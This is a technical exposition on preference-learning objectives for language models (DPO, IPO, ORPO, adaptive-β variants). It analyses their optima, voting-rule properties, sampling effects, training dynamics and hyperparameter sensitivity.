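Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective they call ΨPO. The policy's responses y compete with responses y′ from a fixed distribution μ, typically the model that produced the data, and training maximises

average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

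Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function and τ plays the role of β. The choice of Ψ determines how much a given preference counts.

If Ψ is the log-odds, then under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. This gives the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO. So DPO in effect maximises the expected log-odds of winning.

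Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, but the KL penalty stays finite. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, putting all the probability on one of them gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is 69 even when τ is 100. An infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected response.

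Small samples make this a practical problem. If 80% of raters prefer a to b, three labels will all favour a about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that the margin of every pair grows without limit at any β if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for each response. β affects only how fast the margin grows. The loss also approaches its minimum whenever the policy moves all probability away from the rejected responses and leaves some on each chosen response, however little, so the rest can go to responses that nobody labelled.

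Under a Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, preferences are never exactly unanimous, so with unlimited labels the argument describes only a limiting case. It is more serious for small samples. A unanimous pair also does not always have an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a three-response policy on three labels, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO put all the probability on a at every τ they tried. If c had beaten a instead, each pair would still be unanimous, but the three responses would form a symmetric cycle and the DPO loss would be lowest at the reference model.

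The general condition is that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) reports that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of rankings in CoVal meet this condition. CoVal is an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people ranked four responses to each prompt. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt never meets the condition.

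In practice, DPO models still resemble their reference models, which *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) attributes to early stopping, weight decay and limited capacity. These restraints also break DPO's equivalence with RLHF. In a three-response test, Hu and colleagues added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two solutions coincided without the penalty and moved apart as it grew. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected by unanimous labels because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

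### Identity preference optimisation

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is their proposed fix. It sets Ψ(p) = p, so the policy maximises its probability of winning, which cannot exceed one. The resulting loss for a labelled pair is

L_IPO = ( Δ − 1/(2τ) )²

At τ = 0.1, IPO gives each label a target margin of 5 in favour of the preferred response, and penalises margins above 5 as well as below it. When 60% of raters prefer a to b, six labels in ten set the target for a's margin over b at 5 and four set it at −5, so the squared error is lowest at the average, 1. In general, if a fraction p of raters prefer a, the best margin for an isolated pair is (p − ½)/τ under IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/β under DPO. The table shows the resulting share of a when the reference model gives a and b equal probability.

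| Raters preferring a | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 99.998% | 92.4% | 75.0% | 56.2% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 62.2% |

For a unanimous pair, IPO and DPO give almost the same result at a coefficient of 0.1. At a coefficient of 1, the preferred response's probability falls to 62.2% under IPO but stays at 100% under DPO. For the three labels that led to DPO always producing a, IPO's optimum at τ = 1 is 45% for a, 32% for b and 23% for c.

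IPO doesn't generally reproduce the raters' split either. Hu and colleagues prove that as the coefficient goes to zero, DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the most preferred response, though for DPO this requires that the preferences not be unanimous. When they trained with a coefficient of 0.00001 on preferences generated from a distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, both methods put all the probability on the first response. With a uniform reference model, DPO matches the raters at β = 1. IPO matches a 60% preference at a τ of about 0.25, but at that setting it turns a 90% preference into 83%.

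The fixed target limits how far IPO can correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 that limit is 5 nats, or a probability ratio of 148. The earlier example, with a reference gap of −4.3, would end with a gap of 0.7, giving the chosen response 67% of the pair's probability. If the reference gap were −6, the chosen response would get only 27%. Differences in length alone can produce such gaps, so the limit matters for long responses. DPO has no such limit for a unanimous pair because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, which is also why it overfits.

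*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO also shares a weakness with DPO. Its loss controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall together.

### Raters with different rewards

The Bradley–Terry model can hold for every individual rater and still fail for the group. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, in that case, the ratio π/π_ref learned by DPO ranks responses by how often a random rater prefers each one to a random alternative from the dataset. This frequency is a normalised Borda count, a voting score in which a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

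In their example, half of the raters are of type A and half of type B.

| Response | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. B's reward for response 2 is 6 higher than for response 1, which gives a 99.8% preference for response 2, while A's reward is 5 higher for response 1, which gives a 99.3% preference the other way. The sigmoid is nearly flat at these values, so the two preferences almost cancel and comparisons with response 3 decide the order. If responses 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, DPO ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but ranks response 1 first when it makes up 4%.

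That reversal is between two near-ties and would hardly change the policy. Sampling all three responses equally has a larger effect. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference model, DPO then makes response 1 about twice as likely as response 2, while under the policy that is optimal for the average reward, response 2 is 148 times as likely as response 1. More labels would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

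Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible answers as responses and estimated rewards for three political groups. With uniform sampling, the answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group and did not have the highest average reward. A moderate change in the sampling put a different answer first.

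Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward, even in principle. An even split may mean that all raters are indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one response and half mildly prefer the other. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work that recommends richer feedback, such as preferences among three responses. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which comparisons came from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of rater labels every pair, a loss exists that finds the right policy given enough data, but it can use only the pairs on which all types agree.

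Whether DPO's ranking counts as an error depends on the goal. Averaging rewards gives more weight to people with stronger preferences, so it requires comparing how strongly different people feel. A Borda count avoids much of that comparison, but its result depends on which alternatives are included.

### DPO as a voting rule

Holliday and colleagues treat the raters as voters, the responses as candidates and the reference model as a starting distribution. The DPO optimum multiplies each reference probability by u^(1/β), where u is the response's Bradley–Terry strength, the exponential of its reward. Matching each response's expected number of wins to its actual number determines the strengths up to a common factor. Holliday and colleagues call this the reference-tilted Bradley–Terry rule. They leave out any generalisation between similar responses, so any faults they find come from the way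 DPO combines votes.

If every voter ranks all the responses and the reference model is uniform, the rule orders responses as a Borda count does. IPO is more closely linked to Borda, since its optimum is a form of proportional Borda voting when rankings are complete and sampling is uniform. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(η × Borda score), where η is 1/(τ × number of responses × number of voters).

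Holliday and colleagues compare these rules with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, subject to a KL penalty. They test three properties. Monotonicity means that a response never loses probability when a voter moves it up their ranking. Involvement means that a new voter who ranks a response first never lowers its probability, and one who ranks it last never raises it. Commutativity means that training on two datasets in succession, with the policy from the first stage as the reference for the second, gives the same result in either order.

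| Rule | Monotonicity | Involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proportional Borda, fixed η | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NLHF | Only if τ ≥ 3/8 | No | No |

The proportional Borda results do not automatically extend to IPO, because its η shrinks as the number of voters grows. Holliday and colleagues propose a variant, Borda-IPO, that keeps η fixed.

DPO satisfies commutativity because each stage multiplies the probabilities by a factor that depends only on that stage's votes. It fails involvement because a ballot that ranks one response first also ranks the others, and so can lower the first-placed response's probability. Suppose b has beaten d in 19 of 20 comparisons and c has beaten d in only 4 of 20. A new voter ranks them b, c, d. The odds of b beating d rise from 19 to 20, a gain of 5%, but the odds of c beating d rise from 0.25 to 0.31, a gain of 25%. When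 the model fits all the strengths together, c's strength can rise relative to b's even though this voter preferred b. The exponent 1/β then magnifies the change. If the reference model gives c a much higher probability than the other responses, b's probability can fall.

On one CoVal prompt, with reference probabilities from a Mistral model and β = 0.1, adding a voter who ranked response b first cut b's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. The odds fell by a factor of 19, but because β = 0.1 raises relative strengths to the tenth power, a 25% fall in b's strength relative to a single main rival would be enough to cause this. In another case, with a Qwen model, adding a voter who ranked a response last raised that response's probability from 0.07 to almost 1.

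These are extreme cases. Depending on the settings, one ballot could change a probability by at least 0.01 in between 13 and 332 of the 1,399 CoVal profiles. DPO violated involvement in about 14 to 20% of these sensitive profiles at β = 0.1 and in up to 22% at β = 0.5, which is at most about 5% of all profiles. The median violation was mostly between 0.05 and 0.1.

The violations depend heavily on the reference distribution. Holliday and colleagues used whole-response probabilities, which can differ by dozens of nats, so one of the four responses often started with nearly all the probability. With a uniform reference model, they found only negligible violations. Less concentrated references still produced violations, though some were smaller. When they trained the models with DPO on CoVal rankings, the resulting probabilities closely matched the formula and reproduced nearly all of the predicted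 violations. This is good evidence that real training can reach this optimum when many people rank a few responses to one prompt, but typical datasets are very different.

### Which responses raters compare

Developers choose how to sample the responses that raters see, and Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse how this choice changes the optimum. Their β is the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so in their paper a larger β means a weaker penalty. In terms of τ, the IPO optimum for opponents drawn from μ is

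π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( P(y beats μ) / τ )

where P(y beats μ) is y's average probability of winning against those opponents.

Suppose 51% of raters prefer response 1 to response 2, 51% prefer 1 to 3, and 99% prefer 2 to 3. Response 1 wins every majority vote. But if the three responses are equally common in the data, and a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, response 2 wins 66% of its comparisons and response 1 wins 50.7%. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference model, the IPO optimum makes response 2 4.6 times as likely as response 1. Response 1 would be the most likely only if response 3 made up less than about 2% of the samples. DPO gives the same order because it also ranks responses by their average win probability.

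Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the majority winner first for every possible set of preferences. For any set that has such a winner, some distribution works, but finding it requires knowing something about the preferences. If preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a higher-ranked response's advantage over a lower-ranked one never shrinks as the gap between them widens, IPO keeps the right order under any sampling distribution. The example breaks this condition because response 1 beats response 3 less often than response 2 does.

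Even when sampling doesn't change how the responses are ranked, it affects how concentrated the policy becomes. Take three responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 3, 2 and 0, a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1. If the worst response makes up 80% of the samples and the other two make up 10% each, IPO makes the best response 2.8 times as likely as the second-best. If the worst makes up 10% and the other two 45% each, the ratio is 8.6. Both of the better responses usually beat the worst one, so comparisons with it provide little information about which of the two is better.

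Chen and colleagues prove that a shift in sampling towards better responses always widens the gap between two responses if the better one gains its extra advantage mainly against strong opponents. They show that this holds among the good responses when a few of them, moderately far apart in reward, have much higher rewards than a long tail of bad ones. Language model outputs plausibly fit this description, so better candidates can produce a less diverse policy even with the same raters and the same τ.

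DPO would give a ratio of about 22,000 at β = 0.1 under either sampling scheme, because these preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which the DPO optimum does not depend on sampling. The IPO optimum depends on sampling even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is another disadvantage of replacing the log-odds.

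### Repeated rounds of training

In online training, each round changes the data for the next. Some developers also replace the reference model with a more recent policy. Chen and colleagues describe these practices with two parameters. λ is the share of responses that come from the current policy rather than a fixed source. α sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full replacement each round.

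With two responses and a 60% preference, each IPO round at τ = 1 adds 0.1 to the log-ratio, whatever the sampling. If α = 1, these additions accumulate. The preferred response has 73.1% of the probability after 10 rounds, the same as after a single round at τ = 0.1, and 99.3% after 50 rounds. DPO's changes accumulate in the same way, giving 98.3% after 10 rounds at β = 1. A coefficient that keeps the change in each round small can therefore still allow a large total change.

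If α is below 1, each round mixes in part of the original reference model, and the log-ratio converges to a finite value. With two responses, this limit is the same as for a single round with coefficient τ(1 − α). At α = 0.9, a nominal τ of 1 therefore acts like 0.1.

For more than two responses, Chen and colleagues prove a similar result when preferences are strongly transitive and no two responses have identical win probabilities. With α = 1 and some data coming from the fixed source, the policy converges to the single best response and its entropy goes to zero, however diverse that source or the original reference model was. With α below 1, the policy never collapses completely, but it gets arbitrarily close as λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows.

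Cyclic preferences lead to oscillation instead. Suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability ½ + a, and both the original reference model and the fixed source are uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but it is unstable if

α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1

When majority preferences form a cycle, training can fail to converge, because each round moves probability to the response that raters prefer over the one the current policy favours. With a fixed reference model, all samples from the current policy and τ = 0.1, this happens once each majority exceeds about 67%. With a fully updated reference model, any cycle prevents convergence if at least some samples come from the current policy. A larger τ, more data from the fixed source or a stronger pull towards the original reference model can restore convergence, although with α = 1 the first two are not enough.

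To see whether such dynamics occur beyond constructed examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with human scores for several qualities of each response. They built preferences among four responses by picking a random quality for each pair and applying the sigmoid to the difference in scores. After filtering, 118 sets of preferences were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive. They then applied the IPO formula 3,000 times to each set. Increasing α or λ/τ made the cyclic sets oscillate more on average and drove the entropy of the transitive ones towards zero.

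The experiment did not train any language models, and choosing a different quality for each pair creates some cycles artificially. Real online runs have far fewer rounds and rarely reach the optimum in each one. The collapse result is probably more relevant to these runs than the oscillation, because collapse requires only consistent preferences and a reference model that keeps changing.

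## What the coefficient β does during training

The exponent 1/β describes the policy at the minimum of the DPO loss, but when each pair has only one label, that minimum lies at an infinite margin. A real run cannot reach it, so the final margin depends on how fast training moves and when it ends. β multiplies the gradient, so with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, a very small β slows training and can leave the policy close to the reference model, even though the closed form implies that a small β moves it far away.

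### The gradient of the loss in the margin

The DPO loss for one pair, −log σ(βΔ), equals log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its derivative is

dL/dΔ = −β × e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β σ(−βΔ)

The derivative is negative, so gradient descent increases the margin Δ, and its magnitude, βσ(−βΔ), determines how strongly. The gradient with respect to the model's weights is this derivative times the gradient of Δ, and the gradient of Δ does not contain β.

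Every run starts at Δ = 0, where the pull is β/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so reducing β tenfold shrinks the first step exactly as much as reducing the learning rate tenfold. As the margin Δ grows, the sigmoid weakens the pull faster for a larger β, so a smaller β can end up with the stronger pull. At a margin of 50, the pull is 0.0007 for β = 0.1 and 0.0038 for β = 0.01. A small increase in β strengthens the pull on a pair while βΔ is below about 1.28 (an implied preference probability of 78%) and weakens it above that point.

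This may be why papers describe β in opposite ways. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) associates lower values with aggressive updates, which fits the optimum. *SP²DPO* (2026) associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with staying close to the reference model, which fits the first steps of SGD.

### A model of where training stops

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, turns the gradient into a simple model of a finite run. Training on a pair effectively stops when the pull falls below a tolerance, τ. This τ is unrelated to the IPO coefficient in the previous section. It combines the noise in SGD, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

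Δ* = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

The formula applies when β is above 2τ. Below 2τ, the initial pull of β/2 is smaller than the tolerance τ, so the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above 2τ, the stopping margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls, because the sigmoid saturates at smaller margins when β is larger.

With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone extends up to β = 0.0012, so a run with β = 0.001 stays at its starting point. Above the dead zone, the stopping margin is ln(β/τ − 1)/β. It is 424 at β = 0.002, peaks at about 464 at β = 0.00275, and falls to 275 at β = 0.01.

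### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset with about 36,000 training pairs after filtering. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Each run used SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002 for six epochs. The table compares the model's stopping margins with averages over validation pairs, and gives the per-token KL divergence from the reference model.

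| β | Stopping margin at τ = 0.0006 | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The KL divergence rises and then falls as β grows, so a smaller β does not always move the policy further. The stopping model also predicts the relative sizes of the margins better than the closed form does. For a 60% preference, the closed form gives an optimal margin five times as large at β = 0.002 as at β = 0.01. The measured ratio is 1.6, and the stopping model gives 1.5.

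The absolute values fit much less well. Most measured margins are about a third of the predicted ones, which Kruzhilov attributes to the difference between an idealised single pair and an average over many. The tolerance is also estimated from the sweep itself, at 0.00060 from the location of the peak and 0.00064 from the shape of the margin curve. The agreement between the two estimates shows that the curve has roughly the right shape, but it is not a test on new data.

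The run at β = 0.001 reached a KL divergence of 0.35 per token, so the model's outputs did change even in the dead zone. A simpler explanation is that these runs progressed slowly and ran out of training steps. An appendix to the paper gives a formula for how the margin grows over time, assuming that its sensitivity to the weights stays constant. For this sweep, the formula predicts margins of about 14 and 28 for the two smallest values of β, close to the measured 16 and 28. It also implies that the runs near the peak would have needed several times more training to reach their stopping margins. Limited training time therefore probably explains much of the left side of the curve, and the best β would change with the number of steps and the learning rate.

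### Why Adam usually hides the effect

Most developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW, both of which adjust the step size for each weight. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. Halving β halves both the average gradient and the square root, so their ratio stays the same. β affects the step size only when the gradients are so small that ε matters.

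Kruzhilov estimates that, early in training, ε halves the step at a β of about 10⁻⁵ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on one dataset and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback. Both thresholds fall as the gradients grow. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the policy stayed near the reference model at β = 10⁻⁶ and below but learned clearly at β = 0.001. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 is thousands of times higher than these thresholds, so the dead zone is mainly a concern with SGD or extremely small coefficients. The experiments cover only models of up to about 4 billion parameters, all trained with LoRA.

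### β as a control on KL divergence

Runs with adaptive optimisers support the usual reading of β as a control on how far the policy may move. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β at one learning rate and found that the final KL divergence depended clearly on β. They used RMSProp, which also divides the gradient by a running root mean square, and this probably explains why their results look more orderly than those of the SGD sweep.

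In these experiments, β alone did not determine the KL divergence. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher divergence than the larger ones, and divergence kept growing during the epoch. A developer who wants a particular KL divergence therefore has to measure it during training. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, and many of the runs with small β did best after a quarter of the data.

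The best β also depends on the learning rate. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a grid of β values and learning rates, using AdamW. For the 4B model, the best combination scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning an estimated 84.5% of comparisons between the two. The worst combinations scored below the SFT model. On preference data from the Olmo 3 project, β = 0.01 had the best overall score at every model size, but it was the lowest value in the main grid, so the true optimum may be lower. For both the 8B and 14B models, the best settings for the Olmo 3 data gave the worst result in the shared grid when used on UltraFeedback.

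Mahadik and colleagues recommend tuning β and the learning rate together, but many searches tune them one at a time to save compute. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tries seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 at a fixed learning rate, then adjusts the learning rate for the two best values. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) instead chose the learning rate at β = 0.2 and then varied β. The best value was still 0.2, by a small margin, which is not surprising because the learning rate had been chosen for that β.

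### Loss values at different β

The loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31. A policy trained with a smaller β can therefore have a higher loss despite a larger margin. In the HelpSteer3 table, the mean margin is larger at β = 0.002 than at β = 0.01, but a pair with the mean margin has a loss of 0.58 at β = 0.002 and 0.39 at β = 0.01.

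Kruzhilov compared two SGD runs on UltraFeedback. One used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other doubled β and halved the learning rate. βΔ followed a similar path in both runs because the product of β and the learning rate was the same.

| After six epochs | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 48.6 | 62.4 |

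The losses were almost identical, but the run that moved almost three times as far scored nearly 14 points lower. Losses do not always match this closely; in a similar comparison on a noisier dialogue dataset, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03.

Validation loss is not a good guide to quality, even when β is held fixed. When Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates separately at each β, the correlation between lower validation loss and better benchmark scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Developers therefore need to evaluate the model's responses as well as its loss.

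### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes removing β from the front of the gradient by subtracting log 2 from the DPO loss and dividing by β:

L = (1/β) × log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

The centred-softplus loss subtracts a constant from the original loss and divides the result by β, neither of which changes which policy minimises it. The gradient with respect to Δ becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −0.5 for every β. The stopping model no longer has a dead zone or a peak, and the stopping margin is proportional to 1/β.

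As β approaches zero, the new loss approaches −Δ/2. The gradient on the margin then does not shrink, however well the policy already separates the two responses, so only the optimiser and the length of training limit the margin. Kruzhilov found this version less stable than any with a positive β.

With SGD, the centred-softplus loss gives the same updates as DPO if its learning rate is β times DPO's. Kruzhilov confirmed this on UltraFeedback, where the new loss scored 49.4% and 63.4% at the two values of β, close to DPO's 48.6% and 62.4%. Eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 also showed no significant difference between the losses. The new loss therefore lets practitioners tune β and the learning rate separately, but it doesn't produce better models.

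The new loss is also only partly comparable across β, although the paper says that it is comparable. The two UltraFeedback runs had clearly different training losses, unlike with DPO, but the same margin of 100 still gives a loss of −38 at β = 0.01 and −28 at β = 0.02. Reporting the margin and the KL divergence directly avoids this problem.

### Methods that adapt β to the data

A single β may not suit every pair. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of a dialogue dataset. One kept the original pairs, whose responses were often similar in quality, and the other widened the quality gap by replacing the rejected responses with a small model's outputs. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on the original pairs lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. A higher β helped on the pairs with the wider gap.

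Their method, β-DPO, adjusts the coefficient for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ × [ 1 + α(M − M₀) ]

Here M is the batch average of β₀Δ, M₀ is a running average of M, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, β is 0.15 for a batch whose M is 1 above M₀ and 0.05 for a batch whose M is 1 below it. The method also filters out pairs with unusually large or small margins. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models of three sizes. They also found that adjusting β separately for each pair made training unstable.

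A higher β is meant to make updates on easy pairs more cautious, but it does not always do so. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the pull from 0.038 to 0.048 on a pair with a margin of 5, but reduces it from 0.0047 to 0.0016 on a pair with a margin of 30. Adam does not cancel these changes, because its running averages cover many batches with different values of β. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving some batches more weight than others. Repeating the comparison with the centred-softplus loss would help separate the effect of this weighting from that of a different target.

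*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each preference pair, based on an estimate of how the policy would treat that pair under a slightly higher or lower β. The batch average of these coefficients becomes the starting β for the next step. The estimates treat the current policy as approximately optimal for the current β. This approximation is poor early in training, when the policy is still near the reference model at any β.

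*SP²DPO* sets a β for each preference pair before training, based on an analysis of the pair's content, so a serious safety violation and a difference in style can have different values of β. *Se-DPO* (2026) sets a coefficient for each token. A smaller coefficient gives a token more weight in the loss, so the optimum and the step size change in the same direction, unlike in ordinary DPO.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most of these methods reduce tuning but do not eliminate it. β-DPO, for example, still needs a starting β and adds settings for the adjustment and the filter. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead keeps β fixed and uses a separate coefficient for how strongly raters preferred one response.

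## Odds-ratio and length-normalised losses

ORPO needs neither the separate SFT stage nor the reference model that DPO relies on. It adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so a single run can train a pretrained model to answer and to favour some answers over others. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), released two months later in 2024, also drops the reference model but keeps a separate preference stage. Both losses divide log-probabilities by response length.

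### The ORPO loss

For a response y of |y| tokens, ORPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

p(y) = π(y | x)^(1/|y|)

The loss for a pair is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) + λ × L_OR

L_OR = −log σ( log [ p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w)) ] − log [ p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l)) ] )

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second, L_OR, is small when the chosen response's odds are much higher than the rejected one's, and λ sets its weight. The *ORPO* paper used a λ of 0.1 to 0.25 for its main models, which had 2.7 to 7 billion parameters.

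The geometric mean p is the response's probability raised to the power 1/|y|, without rescaling to make the values sum to one. If a model writes two-token answers from a two-token vocabulary and all four answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25 but a p of 0.5, so the four values of p sum to 2. As Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, p is therefore not strictly a probability. This undermines the *ORPO* paper's interpretation that odds of k mean the model is k times as likely to write the response as not to. A 100-token response with p = 0.6 has odds of 1.5, but the model writes it with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²³.

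Without the division by length, L_OR would in practice be a loss on the ordinary log-probability gap. Even with the division, the effect of using odds depends on how predictable the responses are.

| p(y_w) | p(y_l) | Log probability ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.054 | 0.747 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.811 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.405 | 0.427 |

At 0.6 and 0.4, using odds doubles the logarithm. At 0.06 and 0.04, where the probability ratio is the same, it adds only 5%.

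*RainbowPO* makes the connection to DPO explicit. It shows that L_OR is never greater than

−log σ( [ log p(y_w) − log p(y_l) ] / (1 − p(y_l)) )

and that the two are nearly equal when the p values are close. ORPO's preference term therefore behaves much like a length-normalised DPO loss with no reference model and a β of 1/(1 − p(y_l)), which is 1.67 in the second row of the table and 1.04 in the third. The proof in *RainbowPO* assumes that the chosen response has the higher p, but the bound holds either way because the log-odds are a convex function of log p.

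### The gradient of the odds-ratio term

The log-odds are log p − log(1 − p), and their derivative with respect to log p is 1/(1 − p). The derivative of −log σ(t) is −σ(−t), which equals −1/(1 + OR) when t is the logarithm of the odds ratio, OR. Multiplying the two gives

∇L_OR = −1/(1 + OR) × [ ∇log p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w)) − ∇log p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l)) ]

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so it raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The *ORPO* paper prints the formula without the leading minus sign, so following it literally would have the opposite effect. The error doesn't affect training, because software computes the gradient from the loss.

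*ORPO* also misdescribes the weights 1/(1 − p). They grow as p approaches one, from 1.04 at p = 0.04 to 2.5 at p = 0.6 and 10 at p = 0.9, but the paper says the denominators amplify the gradient when the likelihood is low.

This growth has less effect than it appears to, because the gradient it multiplies shrinks as p rises. A network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. For a one-token response, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p, which approaches zero as the model becomes sure of the token. Dividing by 1 − p cancels this shrinkage exactly, leaving a derivative of 1.

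### Are odds milder than probabilities?

The *ORPO* paper claims that the odds ratio suppresses the rejected response less sharply than the probability ratio does. To support this, it draws 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and plots the logarithms of both ratios. The log odds ratios are more spread out, so a less extreme difference between the two responses is enough for a low loss. But this is largely a matter of scale, since the standard deviation is 2.56 for the log odds ratio and 1.41 for the log probability ratio, and multiplying the log probability ratio by a β of about 1.8 would give the same spread.

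The next table gives a more direct test, using the gradient to show how strongly each version of the loss pushes log p(y_w) up and log p(y_l) down. With the probability ratio and β = 1, the two pushes are always equally strong.

| p(y_w) | p(y_l) | Probability ratio, both responses | Odds ratio, chosen | Odds ratio, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
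| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

When both responses have a p of 0.5, as they might early in training, a loss based on the odds ratio pushes the rejected response down twice as hard as one based on the probability ratio. It pushes less hard only once the chosen response's p is far enough above the rejected one's. If the rejected response has a p of 0.4, for example, the chosen one's must exceed about 0.71.

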